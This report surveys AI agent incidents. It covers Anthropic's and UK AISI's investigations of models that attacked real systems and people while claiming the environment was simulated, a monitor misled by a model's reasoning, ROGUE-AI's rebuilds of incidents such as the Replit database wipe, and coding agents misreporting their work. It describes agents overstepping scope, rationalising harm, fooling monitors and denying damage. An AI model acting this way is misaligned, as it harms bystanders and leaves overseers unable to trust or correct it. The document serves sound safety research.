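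Anthropic showed each piece of this evidence to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the session. That instance judged 66% of it to be evidence of the real internet, while the model had described only 31% that way in the original trace. When the investigators replayed the period of testing, the model again decided that its surroundings were simulated in 75% of the replays.

Later in the run the model recognised a real company's name and stopped, which had reassured Anthropic in July. Resampling made this look much less reassuring, because the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns of up to ten actions from that point. Anthropic doesn't know how likely the model was to stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its choices in one stretch of ten largely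 determined its choices in the next, it might never have stopped.

The model's beliefs did affect its actions, though. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. They also started its reasoning with a sentence they had written. The model backed off every time when that sentence said the situation was real, never when it said the situation was a simulation, and 14% of the time when it was neutral. Inserting text may therefore have had some effect by itself, but far too little to explain a jump to 100%.

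This supports the diagnosis that the model misread its situation, and that its reading was biased. The bias seems to have come from looking for a way to finish the task. When the investigators showed the model only unambiguous evidence that a target was real, it never attacked that target, but it always looked for another one that might be simulated. A model that keeps looking long enough may eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

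Giving the model a way to end the task helped a great deal. The investigators added instructions that let it use a particular command to stop, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason why a failure in the environment made the task impossible. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of an exit therefore contributed to the incidents, and offering one seems to have worked best before the model began looking for other ways to continue.

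In follow-up questions, the model was told that it had accepted signs of simulation and explained away signs of reality, and was asked whether that was biased. It at least partly agreed in every sample, but that agreement overstates the evidence because the question was leading. The comparison of 66% with 31% is better evidence of bias because it doesn't depend on the model agreeing with its questioner.

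### Mythos 5 and the belief that may not have mattered

Mythos 5 spent most of its more than 1,800 actions trying to publish its package. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it looked for a phone number to get the email address, and then for money to pay for the phone number. It never systematically tested whether any of this was real. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

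When separate instances of Mythos 5 were shown each command's output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment for only 1%. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that the session biased the model's judgment.

Some of the gap has other explanations. The investigators asked the separate instances directly whether the output looked real, while nobody asked the model during the run. The separate instances also hadn't seen the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance gave the model good reason to expect a simulation at the start, but it should have counted for less as contrary evidence accumulated, and the reverse happened. When the investigators paused the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88%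 of answers around the time it settled on its plan. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. The model also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

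#### Words that changed and actions that didn't

The main resampling experiment tested whether stronger signs that the internet was real would stop the model. Anthropic edited the output of the last command before the model committed to publishing the package, making the internet look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that this looked like either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

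This result could mean that the belief that everything was simulated played little part in the attack, and that the model mainly wrote it down as a justification. It could also mean that the belief was sincere and the hints were too weak to overturn it, since a model can write that something might be real and still think it probably isn't. The follow-up question at the end of these reruns gives some support to the second explanation. Even after the hints, only 17% of answers acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems, compared with 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error.

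The model did respond when the investigators added one unambiguous line to the command's output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never tried to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line shouldn't have stopped it if its beliefs about whether the host was real had played no part. The most likely conclusion is that Mythos 5 would stop if it were certain of hurting strangers but would go ahead despite a substantial chance of it, which is reckless whether or not its stated belief was sincere.

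The interpretability results are inconclusive, and Anthropic treats them as weak support. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its trace, 44 had activations that the autoencoder described as indicating something real. The autoencoder's descriptions also showed steady signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing", in 4% of the follow-up answers that denied any harm. But the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only reflect the text.

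#### Reminders that wore off

Reminding Mythos 5 of the task's limits quickly became less effective as the model kept working. The investigators inserted a message telling it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the prompt, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and to 40% after three turns. Without the message, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent steps lead it to continue despite the instruction. The company saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

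This complicates the earlier distinction between a lost instruction and a knowing violation. Summer Yue thought her email agent lost its instruction when the software compacted the session. The reminder to Mythos 5 was still in the prompt, only a few turns back, but the model mostly ignored it. Reviewers who find a limit in the prompt therefore shouldn't assume the agent considered it and chose to break it. They should look for signs that the agent took account of the limit around the time it acted. If they can rerun the session, they should also repeat the limit just before the action and see whether the agent acts differently.

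### A second incident without the false assurance

Mythos 5 did something similar in a test that deliberately included internet access. The test was a capture-the-flag challenge from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the attack as serious but reports no real-world harm.

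This weakens the July diagnosis, because a misconfigured connection can't explain behaviour in a test where the organisers intended to provide internet access. UK AISI was also more cautious than Anthropic about beliefs from the beginning. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. Five days earlier, Anthropic had confidently described its own models' beliefs.

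Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later ran resampling experiments on UK AISI's incident. They compacted the transcript just before the model submitted its code and edited the resulting summary to add as many as 16 statements that the project's maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. They then ran the model from this summary. In some runs they asked it about the maintainer, and in others they let it continue the task with simulated responses to its commands.

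After about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well, it continued in 3 of 25. The model's answers and actions conflict more sharply here than in Anthropic's experiments, because here the answers did acknowledge harm.

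The results also seem to conflict on whether a plain statement of reality is enough, since a single line stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route in Anthropic's reruns. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while UK AISI's statements were in a summary of earlier work, which would fit the pattern of fading reminders. UK AISI also let each run last up to 50 turns and counted preparation for an attack as continuing, which gave the model more chances to go wrong.

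Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than Anthropic's less capable models did. They infer that it was reasoning towards the conclusion that would let it finish the task.

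The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that lack of ability wasn't the problem. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the truth are more likely to be valid. A better test would be a case where the model could continue only by believing that something simulated was real. If it then made bad arguments that the thing was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

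### How much the set-up contributed

The September diagnosis doesn't make the operational failures irrelevant. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. Several conditions made the models' errors more likely or more harmful:

| Condition | Incidents | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The internet was open, and the prompt denied it. | All four | Check before each test that the environment is sealed. |
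| The prompt stated no scope. | All four | List the targets, permitted actions and network limits. |
| The fictional target shared a name with a real company. | Opus 4.7 | Check fictional names against real websites. |
| The assigned target became unreachable. | Research model, Opus 4.6 | Confirm that the task is solvable, and end the test if the target fails. |
| The model had no working way to give up. | Research model, Opus 4.6 | Provide an exit without penalty, and test the command. |

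The Opus 4.6 case shows most clearly how the last two conditions combine. The model made its task impossible by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised this and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it attacked somebody else's machine. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others, largely because the model tried to stop. But the model did not ask in any of its traces whether the new direction was authorised, and it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated party in only 1% of them.

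After the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations that test its models to phrase boundaries as instructions. The prompt should read "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence can become false if a setting fails, and a model relying on it then has reason to conclude that whatever it has reached can't be the internet. The instruction still applies regardless of the settings, so a model that reaches the internet can infer that it has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

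How far these conditions excuse each model depends partly on what other models would have done, as in the substitution test. Anthropic restarted the three main transcripts with different models just before the harmful steps. In Mythos 5's transcript, most of the other models held back on the next turn in more than half the samples, while Mythos 5 held back in about 23%, so the set-up alone doesn't explain its behaviour. In the research model's transcript, several other models, including the newer Opus 5, continued most of the time, which suggests a weakness that many models share. These figures are only a rough guide because the test covered a single turn and had models continue another model's work.

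### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way and found no single cause. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Biased reasoning should have become more common during this stage if the rewards had been teaching it. Instead, the share of Mythos 5's training attempts with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training.

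Two findings offer partial explanations. Many training tasks use fake websites and applications, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 also excused reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training attempts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one of these, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway". It was in a simulation, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

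The other finding concerns a decision the company now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable and partly because the company suspected that the tasks made models lazy.

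In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the behaviour. The omission is therefore a contributing factor in the sense used for the Lexington accident, even though the search for a single root cause failed.

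The newer models appear to do better, but how much better is uncertain. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's own 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. They may have behaved well because they noticed the test, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other settings.

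### The monitor that the reasoning persuaded

Mythos 5's trace also misled an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which uses a Claude model to read transcripts afterwards and flag dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the trace led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity was therefore allowed. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

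The company's July review went wrong in much the same way. Reviewers read the same kind of reasoning and accepted its account of the situation. They can reduce this risk by going through the commands and their results first, deciding what these show about the agent's surroundings, and only then reading its explanation. This also makes it easier to spot where the explanation stops fitting the evidence.

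Reviewers should still read the trace. The same monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The commands alone gave little sign that anyone outside the test was affected. Opus 4.7's assumption about permission would also have taken longer to identify without its written reasons. A trace is good evidence of what explanation the model had available, but reviewers need a separate test of whether that explanation caused the action.

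Other safeguards did better on Mythos 5. The classifier that checks proposed actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of its actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's newest monitors, built after the incidents to stop models from leaving their test environments, reliably caught the behaviour. That is encouraging, though the monitors were designed with these incidents in mind.

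### Independent checks

The September diagnosis is still mainly Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four incidents, and promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on these incidents. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

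METR's other publications on Anthropic don't fill the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a company report on risks. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks before the model's release and noticed that it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. The test measured ability and doesn't show whether the misinterpretations favoured finishing the task.

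UK AISI's experiments are the best outside evidence so far, and they support the central September finding that Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were a poor guide to its behaviour. However, they concern a different incident, and UK AISI worked closely with Anthropic on them. Anthropic has published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the trace. To repeat the resampling, investigators would need access to the same model with its security safeguards switched off.

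## Rebuilding incidents to test the cause a report names

Anthropic could test its diagnoses by rerunning the original sessions. Outsiders usually have only a news story or a company statement, which may describe the damage without explaining how it happened. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published ROGUE-AI, a system that works from such reports. It builds two offline copies of an incident, identical except that one lacks the cause given in the report, and runs AI agents in both. If agents do the damage only in the copy that includes the cause, that supports the report's explanation.

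### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that one thing caused another, and break the claim into five parts. The right-hand column shows their breakdown for the Replit deletion.

| Part | Meaning | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user asks for | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | The files, tools and rules that the agent works with | A code repository under a code freeze |
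| Hazard | The part of the environment that the report blames | A test suite that uses the live database |
| Action | The step that does the damage | Running the tests |
| Harm | The loss | Live records disappear |

They then measure the effect of the hazard on a given model:

effect = probability of harm with the hazard present − probability of harm with the hazard removed

If a model did harm in 40% of runs with the hazard and 10% without it, the hazard's effect would be 30 percentage points. The other 10 points would come from something else, such as the task itself. A report's claim holds for a model if the effect is above zero.

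The matched control is the copy without the hazard, and it has to keep whatever makes the harmful action attractive. In the Replit control, the agent has the same bug to fix and the same reason to run the tests, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. If the control had no tests at all, a drop in harm would mean only that the agent had no tests to run.

### From a news story to a rebuild

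AI agents do most of the work in ROGUE-AI. Some searched the web and collected 253 reports of incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem. It confirmed 168 reports and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. It couldn't confirm seven, and found that sources contradicted the other two.

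One of those two was about a Swedish television series. On 14 October 2026, Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeated a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that a production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know about any AI involvement. The story spread anyway, for example in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, described human error in the line under the headline but a destructive agent in the article itself. TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

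A rebuild could not have caught this mistake. An agent working on a copy of that server might well have deleted the season, but that would show only that an agent could have done it. Checking the sources therefore has to come before a rebuild. TV4's finding of "human error" also doesn't explain what the person thought they were deleting.

From the 244 incidents that passed this check, Wang and colleagues kept those where an action the agent chose caused the harm and where they could rebuild the incident without training a model. They sorted the remaining 199 into 38 classes by setting and cause, and made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, including at least one from every class.

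For each rebuild, an agent first writes a card that ties every part of the claim to a sentence in the report. A second agent builds the two copies, and a model from a different company reviews them. After each session, an ordinary program inspects what the session left behind and ignores the agent's account. This matters because Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

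### What makes the comparison fair

A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

1. The harm is possible. A script that acts recklessly must be able to cause it, and so must a model told to be reckless.
2. The harm needs the hazard. Reckless runs in the control must end without harm.
3. The two copies differ only in the hazard. A program compares their files, tools and prompts.
4. An agent doing the task in an ordinary way will meet the hazard. The reviewing model walks through the task to check this.
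5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source. The builder fills gaps with neutral defaults and may not add rules, pressure or hints.

Conditions 1 to 3 make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. Conditions 4 and 5 determine whether the result applies to the original incident. Not every rebuild met all five conditions. In seven rebuilds that reproduced the harm, no control passed the check for a single difference, so part of the measured effect may come from something other than the hazard.

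Five models usually run three times each in both copies, which gives 15 sessions with the hazard and at least 15 control sessions without it. Suppose 8 of the 15 hazard sessions end in harm and none of 15 control sessions do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split this uneven if the hazard made no difference. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose which 8 of the 30 sessions end in harm, and in 6,435 of them all 8 are hazard sessions. The probability is therefore about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation.

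Wang and colleagues adjust these probabilities because a few of 108 tests would look significant by chance. They call a rebuild "supported" if the adjusted probability is below 0.05, "suggestive" if harm occurred with the hazard but the evidence is weaker, and "not reproduced" if no session with the hazard caused harm.

A model that does the damage one time in five could still produce a result of 0 out of 15, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 20%. Pooling the models can also hide a hazard that affects only one of them. If one model did the damage every time and the other four never did, the total would be 3 harmful sessions out of 15. Compared with 15 clean control sessions, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is 0.11, which is too high for "supported".

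### How often agents repeated the mistake

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the model, agents did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of hazard sessions on the 63 rebuilds that produced usable results for it. On the same rebuilds, the rates for the other five models ranged from 15% to 35%.

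Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilds, counting later attempts on those that failed at first. In the main runs, at least one of the five models did the harm in 57 rebuilds, 32 of which were "supported". The researchers then retried the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them without any changes to the rebuild. Another 16 rebuilds reproduced it after revisions such as allowing the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

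The 89% therefore measures whether any model could do the harm at least once, sometimes after revisions. The figure of 32 out of 108 is a better guide to the narrower question of whether the reported cause produces the harm in the five main models. The revisions could have made harm more likely, but the controls received the same changes. In five of the later rebuilds, GPT-4.1-mini did harm in at least half of the hazard sessions and in none of 100 control sessions.

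Some of the rebuilds cover incidents from earlier sections, or errors like them:

| Incident or error | What happened in the rebuild |
|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club's `terraform destroy` | GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in three sessions each. No model reproduced a separate cloud-operations version. |
| Kiro's deleted environment | GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 33 sessions. No model reproduced the cloud-operations version. |
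| The inbox and the lost instruction | GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 33 sessions. |
| A delete command that follows links, as in the 48,000-file case | GPT-5.6-luna did harm in all 33 sessions. |

The last row is the most useful for deciding what to fix. The 48,000-file story comes from a Reddit post about Claude Code that is no longer available, but in this row a different company's model made the same kind of error every time. The error is therefore more likely to be common to many agents and to recur on other people's machines.

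### The Replit rebuild

In the Replit rebuild, the agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and the user reports that a search for executives is broken. A README states that preview, testing and the live site share one database. The test setup code recreates the executives table in that database, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The shared database matches the original incident, when Replit used one database for all three purposes, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

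The models wiped the records in about half of the hazard sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in 66 sessions. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.6-sol did no harm in three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three, so Gemini and DeepSeek probably account for most of the losses. The substitution test therefore makes the original agent look worse than the average suggests. Whether it was unusually careless depends on which models it is compared with.

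The rebuild supports the claim that sharing a database made the loss possible. It doesn't explain why the agent acted during a freeze, because the freeze is in both copies. The AI Incident Database emphasises the repeated instructions not to make changes, but this comparison doesn't test their effect. An agent in the control could break the freeze by editing code, and the program would record no harm as long as the records survived. To test the freeze, the researchers would need another pair of copies that share the live database and differ only in whether the instruction appears.

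How the original agent caused the harm is also uncertain. According to its confession, it ran database commands after its queries came back empty. The rebuilt agent instead runs a test suite, which looks much more innocent. If the confession is accurate, the rebuild makes the error seem easier to excuse than it was.

### What the agents missed

Wang and colleagues also labelled the root cause of each of the 199 incidents. The most common label, with 82 incidents, was "untrusted instruction", which covers agents that follow commands planted in a web page, an email or another outside source. Most of those were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. The main labels among the 72 were these:

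| Label | Incidents | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Whether the agent misread the scope, misread the situation or made a slip |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Whether the agent thought it had permission |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Whether the agent knew it was leaving its assigned scope |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | Whether the instruction was still in the prompt |

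These labels aren't a count of misreadings. When a report gives several causes, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the request was unclear. Wang and colleagues conclude that in the 62 incidents, agents did what their task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. That conclusion fits wrong-target incidents well, but fits less well when an agent broke a freeze or went outside its scope.

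#### Warnings that name the hazard

The stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed what the agent was told and left the hazard in place. For each model, the researchers chose 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had done harm in at least two of its three main sessions. Harm rates in these started at 85% to 98%. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
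| A note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task, available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| The same safe way, named in the task | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note was as long as the full warning, which tested whether simply interrupting the agent would have the same effect. The note changed very little, so the content of the warning must have mattered.

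Stating the consequence also mattered. In the Replit rebuild, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. A model told only that the tests use the live database must still infer that running them will delete records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the fact, so it often failed to draw the conclusion. In STAMP's terms, its process model was wrong about how the system would respond to a command, even when it was right about the system's state.

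Repeating an actual rule had much less effect than a note describing a disaster, which suggests that the note worked mostly by giving information about the hazard. It may also have worked partly as a disguised order to stop.

Warnings are limited as a remedy because somebody has to know about the hazard to write one. The researchers knew because the incident had already happened, but Lemkin did not. Warnings are more promising for traps that recur, such as a file whose contents are stored in iCloud, with only an empty placeholder on the computer. Agents copied the placeholder and deleted the original in every session with Claude Code and with Codex.

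Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't require anyone to foresee the hazard, and the five models did no harm in 135 sessions with this safeguard. However, the user was simulated and approved only actions the task had asked for. Real users can share the agent's mistake, as Grigorev did when he let the agent destroy his course platform.

#### One edit at the harmful step

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes in individual sessions. They cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again. It chose five times with the text unchanged and five times under each of several edits. One edit removed the request for the step or the pressure to take it. Others added a warning early or late in the session, repeated a rule, or removed text written by someone else. This method is much like Anthropic's resampling, but it starts from rebuilt sessions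 instead of the originals.

An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, the confidence intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note had no such effect. With five repeats on each side, only a drop from five harmful repeats to none meets that standard, so the test probably misses some real causes.

Even so, at least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions, and two or more passed in 62 of those. Removing the request or the pressure worked in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning worked whether it came early or late, and the researchers describe these as cases where the agent had never seen the hazard. In the sessions where the request was the cause, the agent may have correctly understood a user who was mistaken about the system.

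Another 42 sessions, 37 of them from DeepSeek and Gemini, are labeled "saw the hazard, acted anyway". A session gets this label when no edit passes, including a warning inserted just before the step, so the label doesn't establish that the agent had seen the hazard in the original run. The standard for passing is so strict that a session would stay in this group even if a warning cut the harm from five repeats to one.

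### A misread situation or an unsafe environment

When an agent misses an ordinary hazard, a reviewer can blame either how the agent read its situation or whoever left the hazard there. Removing the hazard can't show which is at fault, because doing so makes the environment safe and also makes the agent's belief true. In the Replit rebuild, for example, an agent that assumes the tests use a temporary database is wrong in the copy with the hazard but right in the copy without it.

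Three quite different agents would produce the same result in ROGUE-AI's basic comparison:

| What the agent believed | Hazard present | Hazard removed | Hazard present, with a clear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests were safe, although something it had read showed otherwise. | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The tests were safe, and nothing it had read showed otherwise. | Harm | No harm | No harm |
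| The tests would wipe live records, and it ran them regardless. | Harm | No harm | Harm |

The Lexington accident has the same ambiguity. Blocking runway 26 would have prevented the takeoff whether the lights had misled the crew or the crew had not bothered to look.

A warning can show whether an agent was unaware of the harm or disregarded it, at least when the agent understands the warning. On this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was mostly unaware of what its action would do. Reviewers also need to check what the agent had read to tell whether a misreading was careless or unavoidable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol make this check for 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. In 64 of them, before causing the harm, the agent had read a tool output that showed the hazard. The agent's own text never named the hazard before the harmful step, though in 15 sessions it quoted the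 evidence without treating it as a risk.

"Misread the situation" is a fair description of those 64 sessions, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. In the other 100, the agent hadn't read anything that showed the hazard, so the environment is more to blame unless an easy check would have revealed the danger. For example, an agent that runs the tests without opening a README that describes the hazard is more at fault than one whose README doesn't mention it.

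Wang and colleagues found that differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. Models could still be at fault, because if every model misread the same file in the same way, all the variation would lie between rebuilds. The 2% also comes from five models of roughly the same generation. In 23 rebuilds, only older or weaker models reproduced the incident, which suggests that better models do avoid some of these failures.

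For most reviews, the sensible answer is that the hazard and the misreading are both contributing factors.

### What a rebuild can't recover

ROGUE-AI works without the company's logs, so it can't show what was in the original agent's prompt. Reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harm. Replacing this missing text with neutral defaults is reasonable for testing whether a shared database is dangerous, but it works poorly for testing how the agent came to misread its task, because the missing text may be what caused the misreading. A rebuilt inbox can be as long as Summer Yue's, but whether her instruction survived compaction depends on her software and session.

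This gap helps explain the 12 rebuilds in which no model reproduced the incident. Seven of them, including the cloud-operations versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, are based on reports that describe the harmful command but little of what preceded it. A failure to reproduce an incident therefore doesn't show that the report is false. A successful rebuild shows that the incident could happen with the model tested, but not what the original agent was thinking, particularly since the rebuild usually runs a different model.

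The result for a single incident also depends on who builds the test. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But in 5 of the 11 cases, the incident repeated in one version and not the other. ROGUE-AI's averages are therefore more trustworthy than its result for any one incident, which makes it less useful to a reviewer who has only one incident to explain.

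Some incidents are too large to rebuild in full. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test found one another through a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the decision to use the board. They gave 35 agents a task they couldn't finish without a missing key, and 11 of them posted requests for it when a configuration file listed the board. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, no agent posted. The comparison isolates what drew the agents to the board, but it can't show why some agents in the original incident went on to attack Hugging Face.

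Reviewers who have a recording of the failed session can test which step caused the failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. Shah warns that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on that action. So far, the method has identified the right step in artificial cases where Shah had planted the cause, which is an easier test than a real incident.

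*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method that counts a step as a cause if at least one proposed replacement turns the failure into a success. This can identify too many steps as causes. In the `orders_test` case, inserting a backup just before the deletion would have prevented the failure, even if the agent had mistaken the live database for a copy much earlier.

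## How often coding agents misread requests, and how reliably causes can be labelled

Incidents like the Replit deletion become public because something went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misread requests in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which studies 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that misreadings are common but rarely do lasting damage. They had much more trouble establishing why the agents went wrong.

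### Finding failures through pushback

The sessions come from 1,639 code repositories. Some developers published their chat histories alongside their code, and others opted in to a tool that logs sessions. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and 8,300 on a command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

A log doesn't show what the developer had in mind, so Tang and colleagues looked for pushback, meaning places where the developer corrected the agent or complained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of a request in the third. It recorded every breakdown it found, with quotations.

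That produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. Some flagged an agent for doing something unrequested, although the developer hadn't objected, and others flagged it for skipping work that could have happened outside the log. A second pass by GPT-5.4 rejected records whose quotations didn't support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The researchers also tried a looser filter, but 27 of the 30 extra records they inspected were false alarms.

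Looking for pushback misses any failure that the developer didn't mention. Some developers will have fixed the code themselves, and others won't have noticed that the agent misread them. It also misses harmless misreadings, which nobody has a reason to complain about. The sample leaves out most private company work, because it depends on developers willing to make their sessions public.

### What developers objected to

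GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode's symptoms (what the agent did wrong) separately from its cause. An episode could have several symptoms, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | The developer wanted a minimal database change, and the agent built a full migration workflow. |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | The developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. |
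| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | The agent declared a feature complete just before it failed with a database error. |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year. |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | The agent blamed old settings for errors that were in the current code. |
| Overreached | 10.20% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format. |
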